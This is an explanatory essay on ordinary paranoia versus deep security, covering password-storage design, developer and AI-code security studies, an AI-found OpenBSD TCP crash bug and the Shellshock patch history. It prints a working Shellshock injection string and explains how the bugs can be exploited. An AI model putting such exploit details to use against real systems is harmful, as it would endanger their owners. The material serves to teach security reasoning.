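# Ordinary paranoia and deep security: blocking imagined attacks or resting safety on few assumptions

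## Two ways of trying to make a system safe

Ordinary paranoia and deep security are two approaches to protecting a system from people who want to break it. An engineer who practises ordinary paranoia imagines possible attacks and adds a measure against each. Deep security means designing the system so that its safety against any attack depends on few assumptions, each well examined. The distinction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on computer security, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long worked on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the makers. He wrote the essay partly because he was trying to apply deep security to that problem.

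Yudkowsky was dividing up an older idea, the security mindset, which is the habit of asking how someone could make a thing fail. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier illustrated it in *The Security Mindset* (2008) with an ant farm that is sold without ants. The buyer fills in a card with an address, and the company mails the ants. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. He reacted similarly to SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier linked to one owner, who paints it on valuables to prove that they are his. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

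Schneier claimed that engineers think about how to make things work, and that thinking about how to make them fail doesn't come naturally to them. Several readers objected in the comments that any good engineer thinks about failure all the time. Pat Cahalan replied to one of them, rightly it seems, that engineers mostly study unintended failures, such as those caused by a side load on a building or lightning on a power line, while security people study deliberate ones.

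### What a search can find

Yudkowsky quantified that difference with the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program do something its designers never intended, the bad inputs far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe but make up only one in 10^2300 of all inputs. At a billion random inputs a second, the first bad one would take about 10^2291 seconds to appear on average, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Ordinary testing and use will almost certainly never reveal the problem, but someone who understands the program and searches for a bad input may find one in an afternoon.

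Yudkowsky adds that optimization pressure matters more than malice. By this he means any search, by a person or a machine, that selects for particular outcomes and so finds rare states that chance would miss. Security also doesn't depend on outwitting attackers, because a program with no bad states is safe from attackers of any intelligence.

A bug reported in 2026 in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, is close to a real-life version of the thought experiment. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how an AI model built by their employer, Anthropic, found the 27-year-old flaw, which lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols.

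When packets go missing, the receiving computer reports which ranges of bytes arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but didn't check the start. This was harmless by itself, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. Another step in the same routine would crash the machine, but the program could reach it only if the start of the range was both at or below the start of a gap and above the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is impossible for any number. However, TCP numbers its bytes with 32-bit integers that wrap around, and OpenBSD's way of comparing two of them gives wrong answers when they are about 2^31 apart. Real traffic never contains such a pair, but an attacker can send one because OpenBSD doesn't check the start of the range. Both comparisons then come out true,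 and the machine crashes.

In *OpenBSD 7.9*, a 2026 report on the system's next release, Plura judged that this crash had probably never happened in practice. The search that found it took a thousand runs of the model, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. At the bottom of Coral's scale are the "happy innocents", who have no security mindset and can't imagine anyone wanting their system to break. Above them are the ordinary paranoids, who think of attacks, sometimes very clever ones, and block each one. Yudkowsky considers this the easier half of the skill. The harder half is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. For example, an ordinary paranoid looks for a better place to hide the password file, while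 someone with the deeper skill looks for a way to check passwords without storing them. Yudkowsky says the division into two is his own, but he thinks working security professionals would recognise the deeper half as part of what they already mean by "security mindset". Amber suggests the name "deep security", and Coral accepts it without much enthusiasm.

Ordinary paranoia tends to produce lists and patches. A patch stops one known failure and leaves the design as it was. A denylist is a list of what is forbidden, and everything else gets through. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum called compiling such lists "Enumerating Badness" and traced the practice to the early days of computer security, when there were only 15 or so well-known ways to break into a network and a person could think about each one and block it. He reckoned that this stopped making sense around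 1992, when the bad things on the internet began to vastly outnumber the good. The alternative is to list what is permitted and refuse everything else, using an allowlist, a policy known as default deny. OpenBSD applies this policy to non-essential services, which are all switched off when the system is installed, so the owner has to turn on each one they want.

An allowlist isn't deep security by itself, since someone still has to be right about what's on the list. Yudkowsky describes the deeper skill as seeing that a system's security rests on a safety story, and then working on that story. A safety story is the written chain of reasoning for why the system is safe, including every factual assumption it uses.

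The word "factual" is meant strictly. Amber first tries the assumption that the login system keeps out attackers. Coral rejects it because the assumptions in a safety story shouldn't be about parts succeeding or failing. Coral allows "nobody can guess the password" only as a rough draft, since it still just predicts that the attacker will fail. Amber then says the password is too hard to guess, but "too hard" also depends on what the designer wants. Coral wants a pair of statements such as that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (so a guesser faces about 2^50 equally likely possibilities) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries in total. The second statement follows from three others: the system rejects tries less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6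 million seconds, so these limits allow about 780 billion tries, which is under a trillion. A trillion tries against 2^50 possibilities would succeed about once in 1,100 times.

The owner has to decide whether one in 1,100 is good enough, but a person can now check each piece. The 50 bits are clearly the most doubtful piece, because users pick bad passwords.

### The arithmetic of assumptions

A safety story of this kind needs all of its assumptions to be true, so their number matters. Suppose a story uses ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true. The probability that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With only three such assumptions, it is about 86%.

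The strength of a safety argument depends on how likely its assumptions are, as well as how many it has. One assumption at 80% is worse than three at 95%, and ten at 99% (about 90% together) are better than either. Yudkowsky says that two true assumptions are better than one false one. Abram Demski, who last edited the forum LessWrong's *Security Mindset* page in 2022, lists three conditions for a good security argument: it rests on as few assumptions as possible, each assumption is very certain, and the conclusion guarantees something worth having. The third condition is needed because a short, sound argument can still guarantee nothing anyone cares about.

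Treating the assumptions as independent simplifies the calculation, but they often aren't. If the ten assumptions tend to be true or false together, the probability that all of them are true can be as high as 95%. If no two are ever false together, it drops to 50%. A 60% story is one we are 60% confident in, though whether its assumptions are true is already settled. It doesn't mean the system works six days out of ten. If even one assumption is false, an attacker who finds it can use it every day.

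### Odd events that did no harm

People find it hardest to write down the assumptions they didn't notice making. Many companies that didn't want replies to their automatic email used to put a made-up return address at donotreply.com. Chet Faliszek bought that domain as a lark in 2000, and when people replied anyway, he got their replies. Adam Shostack, in *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008), cited a Washington Post report by Brian Krebs that Faliszek had received mail meant for Capital One and Merrill Lynch, as well as network diagrams and vulnerability data from Yardville National Bank.

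The computer scientist Ed Felten used the story in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A harmless failure, in his sense, is an anomaly that an adversary can cause but that does no direct damage. The companies must have known that they didn't own donotreply.com, so they must have thought that mail sent there was harmless. Felten saw two ways they could have avoided trouble. If they were clever enough, they could have thought hard about what might arrive at that address and realised that some of it was dangerous. Or they could have decided that letting mail go astray is bad hygiene and stopped it without working out the consequences, which anybody can do.

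For Yudkowsky, the important thing is that the companies' story relied on a false belief, "mail to this address goes nowhere". An ordinary paranoid who hears about the domain asks how likely an attacker is to register it, and may sensibly decide that other problems are more urgent. Coral would rather use a return address she controls and keep the original text out of the bounce, so that it no longer matters where bounced mail goes.

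Yudkowsky's other example is OpenBSD. He writes that its developers treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, which is partly wrong. In a comment under the essay, Vadim Fomin passed on a correction from a friend who knows the system, that OpenBSD deliberately crashes programs when they break certain rules because stopping is safer than continuing. The developers also don't call every crash a security hole. They label fixes as either "security fix" or "reliability fix", and in November 2026 they still used "reliability fix" for a bug that let a stranger remotely crash one of OpenBSD's network programs.

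OpenBSD's developers fix bugs without waiting to learn whether they are dangerous. *Code Audited for Errors*, a slide from a 2002 OpenBSD talk, tells auditors that it is not worth deciding whether a bug is exploitable. According to the project, its developers have often fixed a simple mistake and discovered months later that it had been exploitable.

An episode from 2007 supports the lesson better than Yudkowsky's version does. Core Security's *OpenBSD's IPv6 mbufs Remote Kernel Buffer Overflow* (2007) includes a timeline of the security company's dealings with OpenBSD. On February 20, Core reported a bug that let a remote attacker crash the machine. OpenBSD's developers had a fix in their development code by February 26, but declined to call the bug a vulnerability. Two days later they wrote that it would be surprising if anyone could use it to run code. On March 5, Core used it to run code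 and could take over the whole machine. The developers released a patch for released versions on March 7 as a "reliability fix" and changed the label to "security fix" on March 9. They had underestimated the danger, even though the crash was evidence that memory was not behaving as they believed. Their habit of fixing bugs first still helped, because they had already fixed the development code when Core showed how serious the bug was.

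### A difference of degree or of kind

Amber complains more than once that she can't see the line between ordinary paranoia and deep security. To her, Coral's solutions just seem cleverer than her own. Yudkowsky has Coral concede that real categories are fuzzy, but answer that the two sorts of solution look like products of two kinds of thinking, and that a distinction remains whichever word one prefers. This is more an impression than an argument, and readers questioned it.

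The commenter John_Maxwell, who had just taken a class in computer security, thought that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia lie on a continuum. The exam scores in the class had one peak, whereas an ability that people either have or lack might have produced two. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's suggestion that many people will prove unable to think in the deeper way, because by Maxwell's account the class mixed general principles with a good deal of detail about specific flaws, and one exam on both could hide a split. Yudkowsky bases the suggestion on his own experience, that of others in the profession, and Schneier's remark that a security mindset is far harder to teach than a subject like cryptography. Maxwell found the remark the most compelling evidence in the essay, but wasn't sure that Schneier had much teaching experience behind it. Maxwell also thought that most companies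 lack even ordinary paranoia. One former employer was successfully attacked because an engineer had used the standard print function where the rules required a safe one, and nobody had ever searched the code for other cases.

AlexMennen said that the donotreply.com attack was simple enough that missing it was a failure of ordinary paranoia. Stuart_Armstrong replied that most things are obvious in retrospect, and that such a widespread mistake must have been harder to see than it looks now. But ChristianKl pointed out that the domain would still receive a lot of mail if only one in ten thousand of the people who could make the mistake made it, so we can't tell from this case how hard the problem was.

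Colin Percival's reply to Schneier, *Security is Mathematics* (2008), bears on whether people can learn the deeper skill. Percival agreed that security takes a strange way of thinking but argued that it can be taught, since mathematics departments teach it. A proof is wrong if it skips a case, and Percival wrote critical code by asking how he would prove it correct. Thinking this way is much closer to Yudkowsky's deep security than to inventing attacks, and students get better at it over years of practice.

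The distinction is better supported as a claim about designs than as a claim about how people think. To test a change, a designer can write out the argument for the system's safety before and after it, and see whether an assumption has gone. If the designer hides a key in a seventh place, safety still depends on the attacker failing to find keys. Storing passwords in a form that nobody can reverse replaces that assumption with one about the mathematics of the scrambling. Someone still has to check whether the new assumption is safer, and by how much.

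## Storing passwords, and security rules followed without knowing why

A website that lets people log in has to recognise the right password, and the simplest way is to keep a file of everyone's passwords and check each login against it. Four well-known improvements on that file each change what has to be true for the passwords to stay secret.

### From a plaintext file to a slow hash

A file of plain passwords is safe only if nobody unauthorised ever reads it. Morris and Thompson (1979), who designed the password system for Unix, the operating system from Bell Labs, describe in *Password Security* an earlier system where this protection failed. In the early 1960s, one administrator of a shared computer at MIT was editing the password file while another was editing the daily message that everyone saw at login. A design error swapped their temporary files, and for a while the computer printed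 the password file on every terminal that logged in, even though nobody had attacked it. Anyone who got hold of a backup tape could also read the file.

Encrypting the password file replaces the assumption that nobody reads the file with the assumption that nobody reads the key. The computer needs the key at every login, so the key has to be somewhere the computer can reach. Yudkowsky objects that someone who can read the encrypted file has probably found a way to read the whole disk, in which case needing the key would hardly slow them down. Encryption still has some value, since it would have made the MIT printout unreadable.

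A one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, removes the need for a key. When a user picks a password, the system stores its hash and discards the password. At login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. Morris and Thompson wanted a design in which neither the password file nor the program had to be kept secret, and a hash nearly provides that. It still depends on two assumptions, that nobody can reverse the function and that nobody can guess the passwords.

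Many of the passwords people chose were easy to guess. An attacker with the password file can hash guesses and look for matches. On a PDP-11/70 computer, each guess took about 1.25 milliseconds, so trying a dictionary of 250,000 words took five minutes. "Password Security: A Case History" reports on 3,289 passwords that people had chosen freely. 86% were short, simple strings or appeared in dictionaries and lists of names, and 15 were a single character.

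Plain hashing also lets an attacker test each guess against every account at once, or hash a dictionary in advance and use the results on any system. A salt is a random number that the system adds to each password before hashing and stores beside the result, where anyone with the file can see it. Morris and Thompson used 12 bits of salt, which gave every password 4,096 possible hashes and made prepared dictionaries impractical. The system's safety then no longer depends on the attacker having no hashes prepared in advance, but it still depends on the quality of each password, because a salt doesn't slow down an attacker who is after one particular user.

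A deliberately slow hash makes every password guess take longer. Morris and Thompson considered their first function far too fast and replaced it with one that ran a cipher called DES 25 times. A user can tolerate a half-second delay at login, but an attacker must repeat the slow computation for every guess. Weaker passwords therefore survive longer, provided the attacker's hardware isn't vastly faster than the server's. That condition was already doubtful in 1979, because DES chips on the market could speed up guessing about a thousandfold. Morris and Thompson altered the cipher so that those chips couldn't run it, and accepted that someone might pay for a custom chip.

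The slow hash also created a small security hole. At first the program hashed the password only if the user name existed, so a stranger could tell from the half-second pause which names were real. The program was then changed to hash the password either way.

This history mixes Yudkowsky's two kinds of thinking. Morris and Thompson say that their design came from countering attacks people had actually tried, and that they kept up a competition between inventing attacks and inventing ways to resist them, which is how an ordinary paranoid works. But the hash, which all the later measures build on, had already removed the assumption that caused the most trouble.

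The hidden key has come back as an addition to hashing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, recommend one more hashing or encryption step with a secret key, which the site stores apart from the hashes, preferably in protected hardware. A thief who also gets the key still has to guess passwords against slow, salted hashes, whereas in the older design a thief with the key had the passwords.

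### Guesses that bypass the login page

In Yudkowsky's safety story for passwords, a password has 50 bits of entropy, or about 1.1 × 10^15 possibilities, while limits allow an attacker about 780 billion tries in a month.

Now suppose the attacker steals the hash file. According to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the 2025 guidelines, attackers can compute many billions of hashes a second on their own machines. At 10^10 guesses a second, the month's worth of guesses takes under 80 seconds, and the whole space takes about 31 hours.

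The statements about the one-second gap, the month and the 300,000 connections are still true. But the step from them to "no attacker gets more than a trillion tries" fails because it assumes that every guess goes through the login page, and nobody had written that assumption down. Coral does plan for a stolen file elsewhere in Yudkowsky's dialogue, which is why she hashes and salts passwords, but by her own standard the story was incomplete.

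One repair is to state how fast the thief can guess. If a slow hash limits the thief to 100,000 guesses a second, trying every possibility for a 50-bit password takes about 360 years. But a password with only 20 bits of entropy, about a million possibilities, lasts only ten seconds. The story now depends even more heavily on the claim that every password has 50 bits.

That claim can fail even when a machine picks the passwords. Morris and Thompson describe an installation that issued users eight-character passwords made of lower-case letters and digits. Searching all such strings would have taken 112 years on a PDP-11/70. But the random number generator had only 2^15 starting values, so there were at most 32,768 passwords to try, and a friendly user found them all with about a minute of computer time. The passwords appeared to have 41 bits of entropy, but an attacker who knew about the generator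 faced only 15.

No amount of entropy helps if the attacker records keystrokes or tricks a user into typing the password on a fake site. A complete argument that the system is secure has to cover those attacks too.

### A capital, a digit and a symbol

For years, websites tried to get users to choose better passwords by imposing composition rules, which require a mixture of character types. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) traces the rules' widespread use to an appendix that Bill Burr wrote at NIST in 2003 and the agency published in 2004.

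Burr's appendix both popularised these mixtures and measured password entropy, though Yudkowsky guessed that the two ideas came from people who reasoned differently. It begins with experiments in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter in English text. From these Burr estimated 4 bits of entropy for a password's first character and 2 bits for each of the next seven. By this estimate, an eight-character password that a user made up had 18 bits, against 52.7 for a random one. A rule requiring capitals and symbols added 6 bits, and a check against a dictionary added 6 more at that length, for a total of 30. Burr also suggested that a system could replace fixed rules by estimating each password's entropy and accepting any that reached a minimum, which is close to what Coral recommends.

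Burr also foresaw much of the trouble. In the appendix, he predicts that people will satisfy the rules in the most obvious ways, with a capital at the start, punctuation at the end or a dollar sign for an "s". He warns that if rules force passwords to look highly random, people will write them down and leave them somewhere handy. He calls his own figures a very rough rule of thumb.

Its calculations also cover only guessing through the login system, a limit Burr stated openly. In one example, 30 bits are enough if the system allows fewer than about 65,000 failed tries over the life of the password, which keeps the attacker's chance of success below one in 16,384. An attacker with a stolen file of fast hashes, making 10^10 guesses a second, could try every 30-bit possibility in about a tenth of a second.

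The rules spread without the reasoning behind them. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) repeated the bit counts and presented dictionary checks and composition rules as ways to add entropy, but included none of Burr's warnings about the estimates or about how people would respond. Burr told the Wall Street Journal in 2017, "Much of what I did I now regret." According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr had looked for data to base the advice on, found none available, and was under pressure to finish.

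In a 1999 paper, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse described how badly standard password policies suited the people who had to follow them, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London. The research began because accountants at the phone company BT noticed that the help desk's password costs were tripling every year.

The same blog cites Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, who traced the rule requiring regular password changes to military mainframes of the 1970s that weren't connected to a network. Press reports, including Reilly's, say that Burr's appendix recommended a change every 90 days, but the worked examples in its 2006 version use intervals of two years and ten years.

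As the password-security company Enzoic notes, when NIST rewrote its advice in 2017 it said that sites "should not" impose composition rules, and the 2025 revision, SP 800-63B-4, hardened this to "shall not". A site that still demands a capital and a symbol therefore doesn't conform to the NIST standard. NIST explains that a person who would have chosen "password" is fairly likely to respond to such rules with "Password1!". The revision also forbids routine password changes unless there is evidence of a compromise, and requires at least 15 characters when the password is the only thing a user needs to log in.

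However, NIST also stopped relying on entropy estimates, because it found entropy hard to estimate for passwords that people make up. It now relies mainly on length. This is awkward for Coral, because a site can't easily check that a password someone made up has at least 50 bits. The site can instead generate random passwords itself, or make it easier for people to use a password manager, a program that creates and remembers passwords.

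The revision also requires a denylist of common and previously leaked passwords. A denylist can work here because the login page limits the number of guesses, so the list needs to cover only the passwords an attacker would try before reaching the limit. NIST says that making it much longer adds little. The same list would be weak protection against someone who has stolen the hash file and can make unlimited guesses.

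### What developers do when someone asks for a login page

The people who build login pages also follow rules whose reasons they don't know. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues ran two studies, in 2017 and 2018, in which 40 computer science students wrote the registration code for a university social network. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. None of the 20 students who weren't told stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 who were told, 12 achieved some level of security, all by copying and pasting code.

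Many of the students who failed said they would have done better for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*). They hired freelancers online to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. They told some of the 43 freelancers in the final sample to store passwords securely, and offered each either €100 or €200. If a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plaintext, the researchers asked for a secure version.

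Thirteen of the 21 freelancers who were told to store the passwords securely did so at first, compared with four of the 22 whose instructions didn't mention security. The difference in pay had no clear effect, though the groups were too small to rule one out.

Even after the extra requests, eight freelancers used Base64, which rewrites data in 64 printable characters so that it can pass through systems built for text. It uses no key, so anyone can reverse it. In Base64, "password" becomes "cGFzc3dvcmQ=". One freelancer said of this method, "It is very tough to decrypt". Another explained, correctly, that the clear password was no longer visible. These freelancers had followed the rule against storing readable passwords but missed its purpose, which is to keep a thief from recovering them.

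Six others used reversible encryption, as in Amber's design, but nearly all of their keys contained the name of the website, which made them easy to guess. Some of them used "hashing" and "encryption" as synonyms, and one who reported using a hash had encrypted the passwords instead.

The remaining 29 hashed the passwords, but ten of them used MD5, an outdated and very fast function. One of the ten added it in ten minutes, without a salt, after calling the request "a piece of cake". Eleven of the 43 scored 6 out of 7 on the researchers' security scale, the highest score anyone reached. Freelancers from a single website don't represent all developers. But these had a median of eight years' experience and all but one seem to have believed the job was real, which weakens the students' excuse.

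### Passwords and other problems in AI-written code

AI models now write a good deal of this code, and they are much better at storing passwords than those freelancers were. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* reported in 2024 that when researchers asked ChatGPT five times to store a password securely, four of the answers used bcrypt, a slow hash with a built-in salt. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) compared AI-written code with old answers from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The gap was widest on password hashing, where the models scored near the top of the scale and the human answers at the bottom. One highly rated human answer used a fast, general-purpose hash, as many people did when it was written. On some other tasks, the models did worse than the humans.

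Password storage has a standard solution that a model can reproduce, but many security problems have none. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that contained each one, and had six AI agents rewrite it from specifications that never mentioned security. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the researchers' attacks in only 25.1%. The researchers chose places where human programmers had already made mistakes, and favoured hard ones, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of ordinary AI-written code is insecure. But the agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated policy, which a standard solution does little to prevent.

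Asking AI coding tools for secure code helps somewhat. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment on 400 AI-generated web applications, adding a fixed paragraph of security requirements to the prompt cut the number of reported problems by about a third with both coding tools. It also led the tools to install more outside software for the security features, and that software can have flaws that don't show in the generated code. *Broken by Default* (2026) found a much smaller effect with older models such as GPT-4o. General security instructions lowered the average rate of vulnerable code from 64.8% to 60.8%, with modest gains in authentication and cryptography and almost none in memory allocation.

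More specific instructions have not yet shown a clear advantage. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared detailed security requirements with no reminder. When a model wrote the code in a single call, 86% of the working programs with requirements had no successful exploit, against 65% of those without. But only 18 out of 28 programs were both working and secure with the requirements, compared with 17 without. When an agent wrote the code, slightly fewer programs were both working and secure with the requirements than without. The samples were too small to settle much, but they show why it matters to count the programs that stopped working.

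Agents also copy security flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every agent wrote less secure code for the same task when the neighbouring code was insecure. Instructions to follow the existing style made this worse, while security hints reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time on average. So they could often recognise a flaw they had just copied, much as some of the freelancers knew their methods were outdated and handed them in anyway.

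### Rules built into tools

Some developers should learn the reasons behind the rules, but most people who build a login page aren't security specialists and never will be. They are far better off following a good rule than inventing their own method, and even better off using a tool that has the rule built in. Yudkowsky similarly asks ordinary paranoids to learn the standard deep ideas and have a professional check their work.

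The student studies tested this directly. Half of the students used Spring, a programming framework that includes good password storage, and the other half had to put together the hashing and salting themselves in plain Java. Among those who achieved any security, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7, while the scores in plain Java ranged from 2 to 6. The freelancers' code shows the same pattern. Everyone who used bcrypt got a random salt, because the library generates it. PBKDF2, another slow hash, requires the programmer to supply one, and one freelancer supplied a fixed value. Of the 17 who used other hash functions, only three added any salt. Freelancers who chose bcrypt may have known more to begin with, so the student result is better evidence.

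But a safe option doesn't help people who never turn it on. Of the students whose instructions didn't mention security, none stored passwords securely, not even those using Spring. Naiakshina and colleagues also cite an analysis of a 2007 programming contest in which developers almost never used their frameworks' built-in password support. The safe behaviour has to happen unless someone switches it off, as with default deny.

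Built-in rules go out of date too, and the people who rely on them are unlikely to notice. Several freelancers trusted MD5 because they thought it was the standard. In its 2025 guidelines, NIST plans for such changes by telling sites to make password hashes as slow to compute as is practical. Sites should also raise the cost factor, which sets how much computation each hash takes, as computers get faster, and record the method and cost factor with each stored hash so that they can move to a better method later. If the maintainers of a library raise its default cost factor, every site that uses the default gets stronger hashes for new passwords when it installs the update, even if its developers don't know what a cost factor is.

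## The Shellshock bug: blocking bad inputs or closing the channel

Shellshock is a security bug in bash that became public on September 24, 2014. Bash is a shell, a program that reads and runs commands, and it came with Apple's computers and most Linux systems. The bug let a stranger run commands on some web servers just by sending a page request. Programmers first tried to fix the particular errors attackers could use, then changed the design so that strangers' text no longer reached the faulty code.

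### How a cookie could become a command

When one program starts another, it passes along a set of environment variables, each with a name and a text value. PATH, for example, lists the folders to search for programs. David A. Wheeler's *Shellshock* (2014) traces the bug to August 1989, when bash's first developer, Brian Fox, added a way for one copy of bash to pass functions (small named pieces of code) to another. The first copy put each function in an environment variable. The second copy treated any variable whose value began with `() {` as a function, whatever its name.

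There were no web servers in 1989. When they came along, many of them used environment variables to hand the details of each request to the program that builds the page. A visitor's cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends with a request, goes into a variable called HTTP_COOKIE. If the page-building program is a bash script, or starts bash for some small job, bash reads that variable too. Suppose the visitor sends this as a cookie:

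`() { ignored; }; /bin/id`

Bash read the first part as a function and should have stopped at the closing brace, but it also ran `/bin/id`, a harmless command that prints which user is running it. An attacker could replace it with any other command. Attackers soon used the bug to build a network of hijacked machines, which attacked systems at the internet company Akamai and the US Department of Defense.

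Bash was safe as long as only friendly programs wrote the values of its variables, and the web servers were safe as long as those values were just text. Each assumption was reasonable by itself, but they couldn't both be true once a web server started bash. In *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond* (2014), Florian Weimer suggested that if someone had noticed the problem when the first such web server appeared, people might have blamed the way servers used environment variables instead of bash.

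Hardly anyone was in a position to notice the danger, because bash's manual mentioned that functions could pass from one copy of bash to another but didn't explain how. Wheeler had used bash daily since about 1995 without knowing about the feature. He thinks someone would have spotted the danger much sooner if the manual had listed everything bash does with environment variables when it starts.

### Six bugs in twelve days

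Stéphane Chazelas found the bug on September 12 and reported it privately to several Linux distributors and Chet Ramey, who maintains bash. They kept it secret for 12 days while Ramey wrote a patch. The bug received the number CVE-2014-6271 in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. Five more CVE numbers followed, and Ramey released six patches for the current version of bash.

| Date in 2014 | Patch | CVE number | Problem |
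|---|---|---|---|
| September 24 | 25 | CVE-2014-6271 | Bash ran commands placed after a function |
| September 26 | 26 | CVE-2014-7169 | A malformed function changed how bash read the next command |
| September 27 | 27 | None | Bash looked for functions in ordinary variables |
| October 1 | 28 | CVE-2014-7186 and CVE-2014-7187 | Certain long or deeply nested functions caused memory errors |
| October 2 | 29 | CVE-2014-6277 | Bash used a piece of memory before setting its contents |
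| October 5 | 30 | CVE-2014-6278 | Nested commands inside a function made bash run the text after it |

Patch 25 made bash stop at the end of the function, but bash still passed the stranger's text to its parser, the code that works out what a command means. A visitor could still create a function called HTTP_COOKIE on the server, although nothing was likely to run it. Jake Edge reports in *Bash gets shellshocked* (2014) that the security researcher Michał Zalewski called the patch fragile because it relied on two assumptions about the parser. One was that parsing a hostile function would not affect the trusted commands bash ran afterwards. The other was that the parser was free of the usual programming errors, though its developers had probably never meant it to handle hostile text.

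The first assumption held for about seven hours. On the evening of September 24, Tavis Ormandy of Google found a malformed function that left the parser in a state where it read the next word of the real command as a file name. In a simplified version of the attack, a server that tried to run the command `echo` created an empty file called "echo" instead. The new bug was less dangerous than the original because it let an attacker run commands only in fairly unusual setups.

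The second assumption failed over the next few days. Two researchers found that a function with more than ten redirections of a certain kind overflowed a fixed-size table in memory. Zalewski ran a fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of variations on an input, starting from one simple function. It produced about 1,000 distinct test cases and, within hours, a crash that an attacker could probably exploit (CVE-2014-6277). A few hours later it found CVE-2014-6278, which was as bad as the original bug because it let a stranger run any command on a machine that had only the early patches.

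Wheeler complained to bash's developers on September 26, in *Issues with exported functions* (2014), that patch 26 just continued the "whack-a-mole" job of fixing parsing errors. Wheeler said the parser was certain to contain many more because "it was never designed to be security-relevant". Wheeler had switched off several websites and stopped buying things online until there was a better fix.

Publishing a narrow patch also shows attackers where the software is weak. Hardly anyone had thought bash's parser worth attacking before September 24, but within days people using ordinary tools had found more holes in it.

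The first tests for Shellshock had the same weakness as the first patch. A popular one tried to make bash run a command placed after a function, so a machine with patch 25 passed even though the parser was still exposed. Zalewski's replacement tested whether bash would accept a function from an ordinary variable. A machine that passed this test was safe from both known and undiscovered parser bugs.

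Some machines received only the early patches, or none. CVE-2014-6278 affects bash up to patch 26. On October 2, 2025, eleven years after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws being exploited, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

### Only variables with the right name

Weimer, who worked on security at the Linux distributor Red Hat, had seen the problem within hours. On September 24, in *CVE-2014-6271* (2014), the mailing-list discussion where the bug became public, Weimer warned that the patched bash still exposed its parser to attacks from the network. The next day, Weimer posted a different kind of patch there, which made bash accept functions only from variables whose names began with `BASH_FUNC_` and ended with `()`. Ramey adopted the idea in patch 27, with `%%` as the ending.

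The web server still puts the hostile cookie in HTTP_COOKIE, but that name has neither the reserved beginning nor the reserved ending, so Bash keeps the value as plain text and never gives it to the parser. However the attacker changes the cookie, the result is the same. The parser still has all its bugs, including any that nobody has found, but a remote attacker cannot reach them through the web server.

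The table above is misleading about which patches mattered. By the time Ramey released patches 28, 29 and 30, the bugs they corrected were no longer security holes on any machine with patch 27. Solar Designer pointed out in *More parser odities* (2014) that even the fix for the original bug became unimportant. Solar Designer also regretted that the only important fix had no CVE number. It had none because the catalogue lists vulnerabilities, and this fix made several of them harmless at once. An administrator who chose patches by CVE number could easily have put the less important ones first.

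Weimer's repair still depends on the assumption that attackers control the contents of variables but not their names. Eric Blake stressed in *REGRESSION* (2014) that Shellshock worked this way. A web visitor chooses the cookie's contents, but the server names the variable HTTP_COOKIE. One of Wheeler's readers set a variable with the reserved name by hand, found that the repaired bash accepted a function from it, and asked whether this was a hole. Wheeler answered that anyone who can create variables with any name and value already controls the program. They can, for instance, set PATH so that the computer runs their own program instead of the real one.

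So the repair added almost no new assumptions. Systems already relied on keeping strangers from choosing variable names, and after the repair they no longer relied on a large parser handling every possible text correctly. The main exceptions are programs such as sudo, which runs commands with extra privileges and may let a user's own variables through unless they match a denylist. Blake also agreed that bash should check variable names more carefully, because a user already on the machine could hide a command in one.

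Christos Zoulas went further and changed bash for the operating system NetBSD so that it ignored all functions in environment variables unless someone asked for them. FreeBSD did the same. This default-deny approach also protects against an attacker who can choose variable names, as long as nobody has turned the import feature on. Wheeler wanted both repairs. But removing the automatic import breaks every script that relies on it, and Weimer's search of Debian, a large Linux distribution, had found a number of these scripts, mostly in software for running tests.

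### The price of the better repair

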